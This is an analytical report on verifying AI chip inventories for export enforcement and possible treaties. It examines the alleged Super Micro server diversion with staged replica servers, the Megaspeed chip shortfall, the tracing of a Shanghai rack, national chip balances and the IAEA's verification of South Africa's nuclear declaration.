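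The arrangement also depends on NVIDIA, which earns money from the customers it is monitoring. NVIDIA knows its chips better than anyone else, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes its aim of fighting "possible smuggling and diversion". But a company that reports a large diversion may lose a customer and expose its sales staff to investigation. BIS should be able to test the system itself, for example by switching off a few enrolled chips without warning and checking whether NVIDIA notices. Trust would be a harder problem under a treaty. China would be unlikely to accept an inventory compiled by an American company's software for the US government, and chips from other makers would need their own software. An international inspectorate would need to run the servers itself and be able to examine the code.

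## The Super Micro case: replica servers staged for a stock count

A criminal case in New York involves an alleged attempt to defeat the kind of post-shipment check that BIS relies on. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server maker. Prosecutors allege that the men used a company in Southeast Asia to send servers with restricted NVIDIA chips to China, and set out replica servers for inspectors to count. One of the three has pleaded guilty and another denies the charges.

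### What prosecutors allege

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and led its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The main official account is a U.S. Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which summarizes the indictment.

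According to the release, Liaw and Chang directed executives at the Southeast Asian company to order servers in its own name. Many of the servers went from the United States to the buyer through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False documents presented the buyer as the final user, and nobody involved had a license to export the servers to China.

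The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The release gives a value for only one group of diverted shipments, which were worth at least $510 million and took place between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

Prosecutors have not given a total number of chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a second version of the release, quotes an FBI official referring to "hundreds of servers", which seems too low. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, including about $240,000 for its eight H100s, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers with 13,600 chips. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers with 67,000 chips.

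The indictment doesn't name the buyer. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) uses press reports to identify it as OBON, a company in Bangkok. OBON is not a defendant. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports US suspicions that some of the chips reached the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned NVIDIA chips in its data centers.

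### One guilty plea and one pending trial

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. The obstruction charge was not among those announced in March.

The plea establishes only Sun's guilt. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). His trial was due to begin in November. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it moved to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

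Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the men had deceived the company too, and its independent directors opened an investigation, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The audit details below come from the indictment, and no jury has yet ruled on them.

### What the auditors and inspectors saw

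As the buyer's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, helping to manage access during audits, and helping to produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data center space.

For Super Micro's audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to store its servers. The real servers had already gone to China. According to Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, one auditor was allegedly off-site, enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer, and received photos and videos of the replicas from Sun. An auditor chosen at random by someone outside the company would have been harder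 to make arrangements with in advance.

The Commerce Department carried out its own post-shipment verification in December 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly put labels and serial-number stickers on some of the same replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun then made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment.

The release does not give the results of either check, and it describes the December staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection. The defendants allegedly decided to reuse the replicas, which suggests that nobody had exposed them in August. At some point BIS ordered a halt to all shipments to the buyer, and the order was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment, according to Quartz (2026). Whether the August audit, the December inspection or some other information prompted the order is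 unclear, so the replicas may never have fooled a government inspector.

### How the accounts can balance when the stock is gone

Suppose the buyer received the 1,700 servers from the earlier estimate, sent them all to China without recording it, and put a labeled replica in place of each one. An auditor who counted labels would get this balance:

| | Servers |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 |
| Recorded arrivals | + 1,700 |
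| Recorded departures | − 0 |
| Labels counted | − 1,700 |
| Servers unaccounted for | 0 |

The balance is zero even though the building contains no working servers, because the auditor has counted labels instead of servers. A physical inventory is useful because it can contradict the records. If the buyer controls both the records and the labels, comparing them only shows whether the buyer kept them consistent.

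Inspectors can find this kind of fraud, like diversion into D at a nuclear plant, only by checking the items themselves, so reading more labels would not have helped. If every server in the stock is a replica, trying to start any one of them will expose the fraud. If only a tenth are replicas, testing 29 servers chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Even a perfect audit in August would have come about three months after the spring shipments. At 40 percent utilization, 13,600 H100s could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about three weeks. Late detection still helps export enforcement because officials can stop further shipments and prosecute, but under a treaty that banned such runs, the violation would already be complete.

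### Starting the machines

Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should physically test whether equipment works and examine its labels for tampering. Testing a server in a warehouse means unpacking it, connecting it to power and waiting for it to start. A server with eight H100s needs around 12 kilowatts at full load, including its share of cooling, so most warehouses could probably run one or two at a time. At an hour each, 29 tests would take one inspector about four working days.

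The inspector has to choose which servers to start, because the buyer could keep a few genuine ones for demonstrations. An old server with cheap chips would also start, so the inspector must confirm the chips' identities by attestation.

An auditor could not do this from photographs. Even with live attestation over the internet, the real server could answer from China while a replica stood in front of the camera. The inspector needs to be in the room with the server disconnected from outside networks, or at least to measure the delay in its replies.

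### Freight going out

Avellar and Grunewald also propose matching export documents with carriers' tracking data, waybills and warehouse receiving records. In this case, those records would have shown that the servers reached the buyer, which prosecutors agree they did. Records of what left the buyer's warehouse would have shown the diversion.

Shipments this large are hard to hide from everyone. If a packed server weighs about 100 kilograms, 1,700 of them weigh 170 metric tons, more than a Boeing 747 freighter can carry in one flight. Even if the boxes are unmarked, the carrier has to record their number, weight and destination. A company that had supposedly put its servers in storage would have to explain why it was sending out tons of freight. Auditors could ask for the logistics company's invoices and loading dock footage for the weeks after each delivery.

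They should get these records from the carrier or from customs, because the buyer could leave out the shipments that matter. That may be difficult across borders. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracing chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. More simply, a manufacturer can make access to outgoing freight records a condition of sale and refuse further orders if the buyer won't provide them.

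### Repairs and the storage excuse

A buyer that runs tens of thousands of chips should also be sending some back for repair. At the replacement rate on the University of Illinois system, about 300 of 67,000 chips would fail each year. An NVIDIA spokesperson says in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) that the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. A large customer that never asks for a replacement is therefore worth a visit, although some buyers may use other repair shops.

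The buyer can answer several of these questions by saying that the servers are still in their boxes, where they use no electricity and rarely need repairs. This excuse is plausible for a few weeks, because a data center may open later than planned. It is less plausible after a year, because leaving 67,000 H100s idle for that long would forgo about $1 billion in revenue at the October 2025 rental price of $1.70 per chip per hour, if the buyer could have rented them all out.

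Exporters could therefore set a deadline for each shipment to be installed and running. A buyer that missed the deadline would have to let an inspector test a sample of the stored servers, and could not order more until the sample passed.

### Purchases compared with the electricity supply

Comparing the size of the orders with the buyer's capacity to use them required the least access. Grunewald estimates that $2.5 billion worth of servers would have required over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. By a rough calculation, 67,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each would also need about 100 megawatts.

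If the national total were 300 megawatts, the buyer would have needed a third of it. According to The Star, OBON had announced plans in 2024 to put NVIDIA servers in a small data center in Bangkok. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, since a company can expand quickly and might rent space in a neighboring country. But it would have given Super Micro good reason to stop shipping until the buyer showed where the servers would run.

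This comparison uses the manufacturer's order book and public figures on data centers. Unlike power accounting at a declared site, it needs no meter readings, and it can be done before anything ships. The auditors counted the stock in August, after the servers had allegedly left.

The alleged false leases suggest that someone at Super Micro asked about capacity, or that the defendants expected the question. A lease supplied by the buyer is weak evidence because the buyer is the one under investigation. The data center's owner could confirm the lease, and the electricity company could confirm how much power the building can draw. A forger would then need help from both companies, or would have to invent a data center, which anyone could check by visiting the address.

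The method works only for large purchases in places with little data center capacity. The $510 million of servers shipped in the spring of 2025 would have needed about 20 megawatts, which might have fit into existing Thai data centers. A thousand H100s need only 1.5 megawatts and would not show up in national figures almost anywhere. In a country with several thousand megawatts of capacity, even the full $2.5 billion order would not look impossible, so the manufacturer would have to check the power supply at each of the buyer's sites.

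## The Megaspeed case: 50,000 chips not found in a count

NVIDIA counted the chips of one large customer, Megaspeed International, and found about 50,000 fewer than import records showed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that installs NVIDIA servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials suspect that some of its chips ended up in China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and NVIDIA says it has since found the missing chips, but neither company has published figures that would let an outsider check their claims.

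### The imports and the audit

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in March 2023. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, cites Bloomberg's findings that it became the largest buyer of NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia and imported at least $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA hardware by November 2025. Those imports contained at least 136,000 chips, according to Grunewald. When NVIDIA audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. If Megaspeed had no AI chips before 2023, the balance looks like this:

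| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 2023 | 0 |
| Imports, 2023 to November 2025 | + 136,000 |
| Departures | No published figure |
| Found by NVIDIA, late 2025 | − 86,000 |
| Shortfall to explain | 50,000 |

The shortfall is 37 percent of the imports. If the missing chips were all H100s, they could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about six days at 40 percent utilization. The gap is too large to come from miscopied serial numbers, so either many chips were gone or one of the two figures left out a whole group of chips, such as those in certain warehouses or from one supplier.

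The second possibility matters because accounts of the 50,000 differ. Grunewald describes them as chips that the auditors looked for and could not find. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the count NVIDIA gave US officials of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. In that version, the gap may be between two sets of records rather than between the records and the chips on site.

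This would also explain why NVIDIA told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. If NVIDIA's list contained only 86,000 chips and its staff found all of them, the count would have matched the list even though nobody had looked for the other 50,000.

A small random sample could have revealed a loss this large. With 37 percent of the chips missing, checking seven gives a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that isn't there. The sample must be drawn from a list of all 136,000 chips, because a sample of any size from a list of only the other 86,000 would have shown none missing.

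NVIDIA's list could have been incomplete even if the company hid nothing, because it sells most of its chips through server makers. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that this supply chain has "sources of leakages," according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). A complete list would have required sales records from every server maker and reseller that supplied Megaspeed. If one supplier had failed to reply, the list could have missed thousands of chips.

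### "Substantially" all, or every one

In December 2025, NVIDIA told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, while Jensen Huang has said NVIDIA "counted every one".

These are different claims. If "substantially" means 99 percent, 1,360 chips are unaccounted for, and if it means 95 percent, 6,800 are. If they were H100s, 1,360 chips could complete the same training run in about seven months, and 6,800 could do it in six weeks. Finding 99 percent of a customer's stock would be reassuring for export enforcement, but a treaty inspector would still have to look for the rest.

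NVIDIA had told US officials that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. NVIDIA declined to comment. The servers may have been registered under a subsidiary's name, Megaspeed may have moved them out after the visit, or NVIDIA's staff may never have seen any servers at those sites. A visit report with the address, the date and a list of serial numbers would probably settle the matter quickly.

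Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). On November 12, 2026, the company announced that it had hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and to verify its compliance with export controls. Public reports give no completion date.

### When NVIDIA stopped selling

Jensen Huang testified that Megaspeed kept some equipment in boxes before installing it and resisted when NVIDIA wanted to examine certain units. NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list in June 2025, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Huang said he learned of the decision afterward and could not confirm whether NVIDIA had told the Commerce Department about its concerns.

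A joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gives the same month for the ban. It adds that Commerce had asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, so the resistance to inspections may not have been the only reason for the ban. In the summer of 2026, Teter reportedly told a White House official that another reason was the bad publicity around Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

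The ban did not stop deliveries. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The GB300 belongs to Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. NVIDIA says the ban is still in force and that Commerce has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since then. Replacements can't account for a delivery of this size. At the failure rate of the University of Illinois system, a fleet of 136,000 chips would need about 600 replacements a year, so 17,544 would last almost 29 years.

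A more plausible innocent explanation is that a server maker bought the chips before June and delivered the finished machines five months later. Or a server maker or middleman may have ignored the ban or not known of it. NVIDIA's records should show when it shipped each chip and to whom, so NVIDIA could resolve this without visiting anyone.

### What would close the balance

Jensen Huang may be right that every chip is present. To show it, someone would have to supply several pieces of information that have not been made public. Without each one, the same facts fit both an honest company and a dishonest one:

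| Missing information | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers for each shipment | Customs recorded some chips twice as they moved between countries | Megaspeed showed the same chips at two sites |
| A single count date | Chips arrived after the auditors had left | Megaspeed moved chips from one site to the next ahead of the auditors |
| Warehouse stock | Servers were waiting for space in a data center | The boxes were empty or held replicas |
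| Re-exports | Chips went to affiliates, lawful buyers or repair depots | Chips went to China |
| An independent counter | NVIDIA made an honest count and kept customer data private | NVIDIA overlooked a shortfall that would embarrass it |

The first row could matter a lot, because Megaspeed has subsidiaries in several countries. If it imported 10,000 chips into Malaysia and then sent them to Indonesia, they would appear in both countries' import records, and the total would be 10,000 too high even though no chips were missing. A list of serial numbers would show the duplicates. It would also show whether the chips NVIDIA found in the extra warehouses were ones it had already counted.

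Timing could explain another part of the gap. The 136,000 imports run through November 2025, so they probably include the 17,544 GB300 chips. If those chips arrived after NVIDIA's first visits, they account for about a third of the shortfall, leaving about 32,500 chips unexplained. Using a single cutoff date for imports and stock, with a freeze on movements between sites, would show whether timing explains part of the gap.

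The warehouses need the closest inspection. If all 50,000 missing chips were in boxes, they would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers. At the October 2025 rental price for H100s, leaving that many idle would cost Megaspeed about $2 million a day in lost revenue. A delayed data center could force Megaspeed to store them for a while, but a rental company would need a good reason to keep more than a third of its stock in storage. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case are a reason to power on a random sample of the servers rather than count boxes.

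The balance lacks a figure for re-exports. To get one, investigators would need export records from Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and receipts from whoever received the chips. Smugglers would not declare an export to China honestly, but if Megaspeed claimed that 5,000 chips had gone to a buyer in Thailand, inspectors could look for them there.

Even a complete count would not show who was using the chips. Grunewald notes that renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

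### Choosing someone to count

NVIDIA is a poor choice as the sole auditor because, as with Fleet Intelligence, it would be checking its own customer. A large shortfall would also raise questions about NVIDIA's own compliance checks. These conflicts of interest don't show that the count was dishonest, but they do mean that a phrase like "counted every one" can't replace a published result.

The law firm's census has a similar weakness, since Megaspeed is paying for it. Lawyers would risk their careers by signing a report they knew to be false. But they depend on their client for access, and the client can usually decide whether to release the findings, so an unfavorable census might never become public.

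Agents from BIS and Singaporean law enforcement, who are independent of both companies, made an on-site check at Megaspeed in June 2025. They also interviewed Alice Huang, whom the joint statement calls the chief executive. The statement does not give the number of chips they saw. The check took place before the GB300 deliveries and NVIDIA's audit, so it can't close a balance that ends in November.

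A better arrangement would separate the jobs. Server makers and customs offices would supply the list of arrivals, and a government or an auditor it appointed would choose which chips to check and visit the sites. NVIDIA would help only with attestation and with identifying suspected replicas. Megaspeed could pay for the audit, provided it had no say in who was hired or what was published. The auditor should report the number of chips found by model and site, and NVIDIA and Megaspeed should both be able to explain the differences before publication.

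BIS filed a rule on November 23, 2026, adding Megaspeed, its parent company Swiftdata and five other firms to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Anyone sending them goods covered by US export rules now needs a license, which BIS will refuse by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Legal deliveries should therefore fall almost to zero. An auditor who started now could use the rule's date as a cutoff and would have far fewer new deliveries to reconcile than NVIDIA did a year earlier.

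### Where the inquiries stand

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. As Bot Mutiny points out, the rule does not state that any diversion took place. A listing requires less evidence than a conviction, so this one doesn't show what happened to the 50,000 chips.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal one. Reports differ on how Commerce came to pause its inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the New York Times' account that the halt followed the lawyer's intervention. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department's request. Both could be true, since the first describes the order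 of events and the second gives an official reason. As of November 11, there were no known charges against NVIDIA or Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes.

Singapore's investigation was still open in late November, and its government says it is working with the United States on enforcement. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary exported hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (2026). Of the three inquiries, Malaysia's deals most directly with the missing departures.

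The US Congress is also investigating the case. House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours on December 1, two days before the Senate hearing (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He acknowledged to the senators that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. But in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that NVIDIA would keep investigating. The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

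### A rack traced back from Shanghai

In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips, including 72 in a GB300 rack, at a Shanghai data center with links to Alice Huang (Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) carried the story). The reporters started with a rack in China and worked back to its maker, whereas an auditor starts with a list and looks for the chips.

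The serial numbers came from financing documents. Chinese records describe the rack as security for a $14 million loan and list a second Blackwell server at the same site, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). Borrowers have to identify equipment precisely so that lenders know what they can seize if a loan isn't repaid. A borrower may therefore give a bank the serial number of a smuggled rack that it would never show an export inspector.

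Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around NVIDIA chips, made the rack. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to a server it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP report, says only that Gigabyte was still investigating whether it was the same rack. The match is probably right, but Gigabyte has not published the records behind it.

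Gigabyte says it doesn't know how the rack reached China. It had required the customer to give written assurances that the servers would not go to a forbidden destination. Gigabyte has not named the customer, but it says it shipped the rack under an export license, so the authority that issued the license should be able to identify the customer from its files. Investigators could then ask the customer for the rack or a record of its sale, and trace each later sale the same way.

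The evidence connecting the rack to Megaspeed is circumstantial. Megaspeed imported thousands of GB300 chips into Malaysia at about the same time, and TechSpot cites shipping records that list a Gigabyte unit among the suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. But other Malaysian companies buy NVIDIA servers, and Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025, before the rack was shipped. At the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the Shanghai chips as evidence that Jensen Huang could not have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, but that follows only if the Shanghai chips belonged to Megaspeed.

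The Shanghai site may hold more. Reuters found Chinese central bank records listing up to $270 million in AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had pledged as collateral for loans. Much of it was registered at the same facility. At the import price of Megaspeed's GB300 chips, $270 million would buy about 6,000 chips. Valuing each rack at the $14 million loan it secured gives only about 1,400. Either figure is a small part of 50,000, and the equipment may have come from several sources.

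Tracing revealed, through one document, what a sample would almost certainly have missed. The 17,544 GB300 chips would fill about 244 racks. If one rack had gone to Shanghai, inspectors would have had to open about 232 to have a 95 percent chance of noticing. But tracing works only for equipment that someone happens to find, and smugglers who pay cash leave no loan records.

The two methods would work best together. If investigators had a list of the missing serial numbers, they could check the Shanghai rack against it in seconds. Neither NVIDIA nor Megaspeed has published such a list, so outsiders can't tell whether the rack was ever part of Megaspeed's stock.

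## Reconciling a country's declared chips with production and imports

A count at declared data centers would have revealed that the Shanghai rack was missing only if the Malaysian customer had first listed it on an inventory. Likewise, a country can account for every chip listed at its declared sites while an undeclared site keeps running. To find chips that no site has listed, inspectors need an independent figure for how many chips the country should have.

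### The national balance

Inspectors can get that figure by applying the chip balance to the country as a whole:

opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − destruction − sum of site inventories = chips unaccounted for

Here is an invented example, which goes back far enough that the opening stock is zero:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made in the country | + 400,000 |
| Imports | + 5,000,000 |
| Exports | − 300,000 |
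| Certified destruction | − 100,000 |
| National book inventory | 5,000,000 |
| Sum of site inventories | − 4,800,000 |
| In transit, at dealers or with owners too small to declare | − 120,000 |
| Chips unaccounted for | 80,000 |

Every declared site has a balance of zero, but 80,000 chips are still missing, which would be enough to fill two 100-megawatt sites. The table leaves out sales within the country because they only move chips from one owner to another.

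A government could try to hide 80,000 chips in the entry for dealers and small owners by claiming that small businesses had bought them, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of those businesses. Each chip model needs its own balance, as it does at a single site.

### Matching both reports of a transfer

When chips move between two declared sites, the sender and the receiver should each report the move. Suppose a data center with 10,000 chips sells 100 eight-chip servers to a cloud company. The data center reports that 800 chips have left and lists their serial numbers, but the cloud company reports nothing. The data center's book inventory falls to 9,200, which matches the number of chips inspectors find there. The cloud company's books also balance, because it never recorded the servers and they aren't at its site.

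The sale leaves the national balance 800 chips short, which would be easy to overlook in a country with 5 million chips. But a registry that compared the two companies' reports would show 800 serial numbers reported as sent but not as received. If these were still unmatched after a month, inspectors could ask the cloud company whether it had bought the servers and the carrier where it had delivered them.

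If the cloud company reported the sale but the seller didn't, the seller's next count would help explain why. A count 800 chips below its records would suggest that the seller forgot to record the departure. If the count matched the records, the seller probably sold chips it had never declared. Comparing the two companies' reports can't expose a sale that both report falsely, so inspectors still have to examine chips at the receiving site.

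Comparing two countries' customs statistics is a crude version of this check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 8,000 servers at $400,000 each.

Two countries can record the same shipment differently without either lying. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that China records the country that made the goods, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. This helps explain why the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting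 to China. Nanos and colleagues still think that many of these servers are AI servers, because the Malaysian and Indonesian trade figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs.

False descriptions cause further gaps. Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If the servers had got through, Malaysia's server export statistics would have omitted them. Matching chips by serial number avoids discrepancies caused by different customs rules, and a chip that left under a false description would still be recorded under its last declared owner.

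### South Africa's first inventory

Nuclear inspectors have already had to check whether a country's first declaration was complete. South Africa's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in September 1991, after the country had been producing enriched uranium for more than a decade. Six weeks later South Africa submitted a list of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete.

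The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors checked the country's uranium declaration. They measured the declared uranium, but that could not reveal material missing from the list, so they also used production records to work out how much the country should have. South Africa provided import figures, operating and accounting records from its two enrichment plants, and data on the older plant's electricity use since 1980. The rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but many had survived from the mid-1970s.

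The team calculated a balance of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, for each plant. An enrichment plant divides uranium into an enriched stream and a depleted one, and the uranium-235 in the two streams should add up to the amount that went in, but at both plants the amounts didn't match. The older plant had made the highly enriched uranium, so an error there could have concealed weapons material. The IAEA thought the accounting system might have caused the mismatch, because the plant's managers saw little value in depleted uranium and had no formal program for checking their measurements of it. The electricity, equipment and production records were consistent with one another and with the declared output.

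The team concluded that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. About six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. During its first round of work, the team had visited an air force range in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a weapon there, but it had dug two test shafts.

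The uranium inventory proved more reliable. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had melted down the uranium from its six finished weapons and an unfinished seventh. It returned the last of this uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. South Africa could therefore include all of it in the first inventory without mentioning weapons. The team compared the corporation's transfer records with those of Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had been returned.

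After four more visits, the team had resolved much of the discrepancy at the older plant. It also used operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and found the result consistent with the declaration. The newer plant's discrepancy was still unresolved in September 1993, though that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental weapons, because the staff considered it ordinary metal. South Africa also refused to name some foreign suppliers, so the team could not see their shipping documents.

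Verifying South Africa's nuclear declaration took almost two years and 22 inspection missions, even though the country cooperated and had only two enrichment plants. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days for the first chip register. Governments could meet that deadline with a provisional list, but inspectors would probably need years to check it. Negotiators should require companies, as soon as talks begin, to preserve their production and sales records, because South Africa's records survived only by luck.

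### What outsiders know about the number of chips

Chip makers don't consistently publish their sales, so outsiders have to estimate them. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the company's revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models, and divides each share by an estimated price. The chip count depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that amounts to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or about 5 million at $25,000.

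In late 2025, Jensen Huang disclosed how many chips NVIDIA had shipped outside China, which allows a rare check on the method:

| Shipments through October 2025, excluding China | NVIDIA's figure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,000,000 | 4,300,000 | + 300,000 |
| Blackwell | 3,000,000 | 2,540,000 | − 460,000 |
| Total | 7,000,000 | 6,840,000 | − 160,000 |

This outside estimate of the total is only about 2 percent too low, partly because the model overestimated one generation and underestimated the other. NVIDIA's own figures also appear to be rounded.

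Estimates for most individual chip models are less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent confidence intervals that typically span a factor of about two, so an estimate of 5 million could have an interval of 3.5 to 7 million. The database includes retired chips and leaves out many smaller makers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch's later work on smuggling implies roughly 22 million by the end of 2025. The total must now be much higher, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

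Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. It estimates that since 2022, about 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. But customs records are an uncertain basis for a national balance. AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that the United States reports importing only about $40 billion of chips of all kinds, far too little to account for the chips it uses. Many of the others probably arrive inside phones, servers and other products, which customs officers record under other headings.

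### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggled chips appear in the exporter's records as sales to another country and may not appear in China's records. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Only the smuggled chips belong in China's national balance, because the chips used remotely are in other countries. He also cites a report that one network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. By comparison, he estimates that about 40,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips have entered mainland China legally since the United States allowed their sale in December 2025.

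Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares its estimate of the total number of chips smuggled with two others. Grunewald and Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Zakaria made the other for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
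| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates aren't fully independent, because both later ones build on the work of Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. From indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, it estimated about 530,000 H100-equivalents, after adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases. From the number of Chinese dealers and their typical sales, it estimated about 700,000. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

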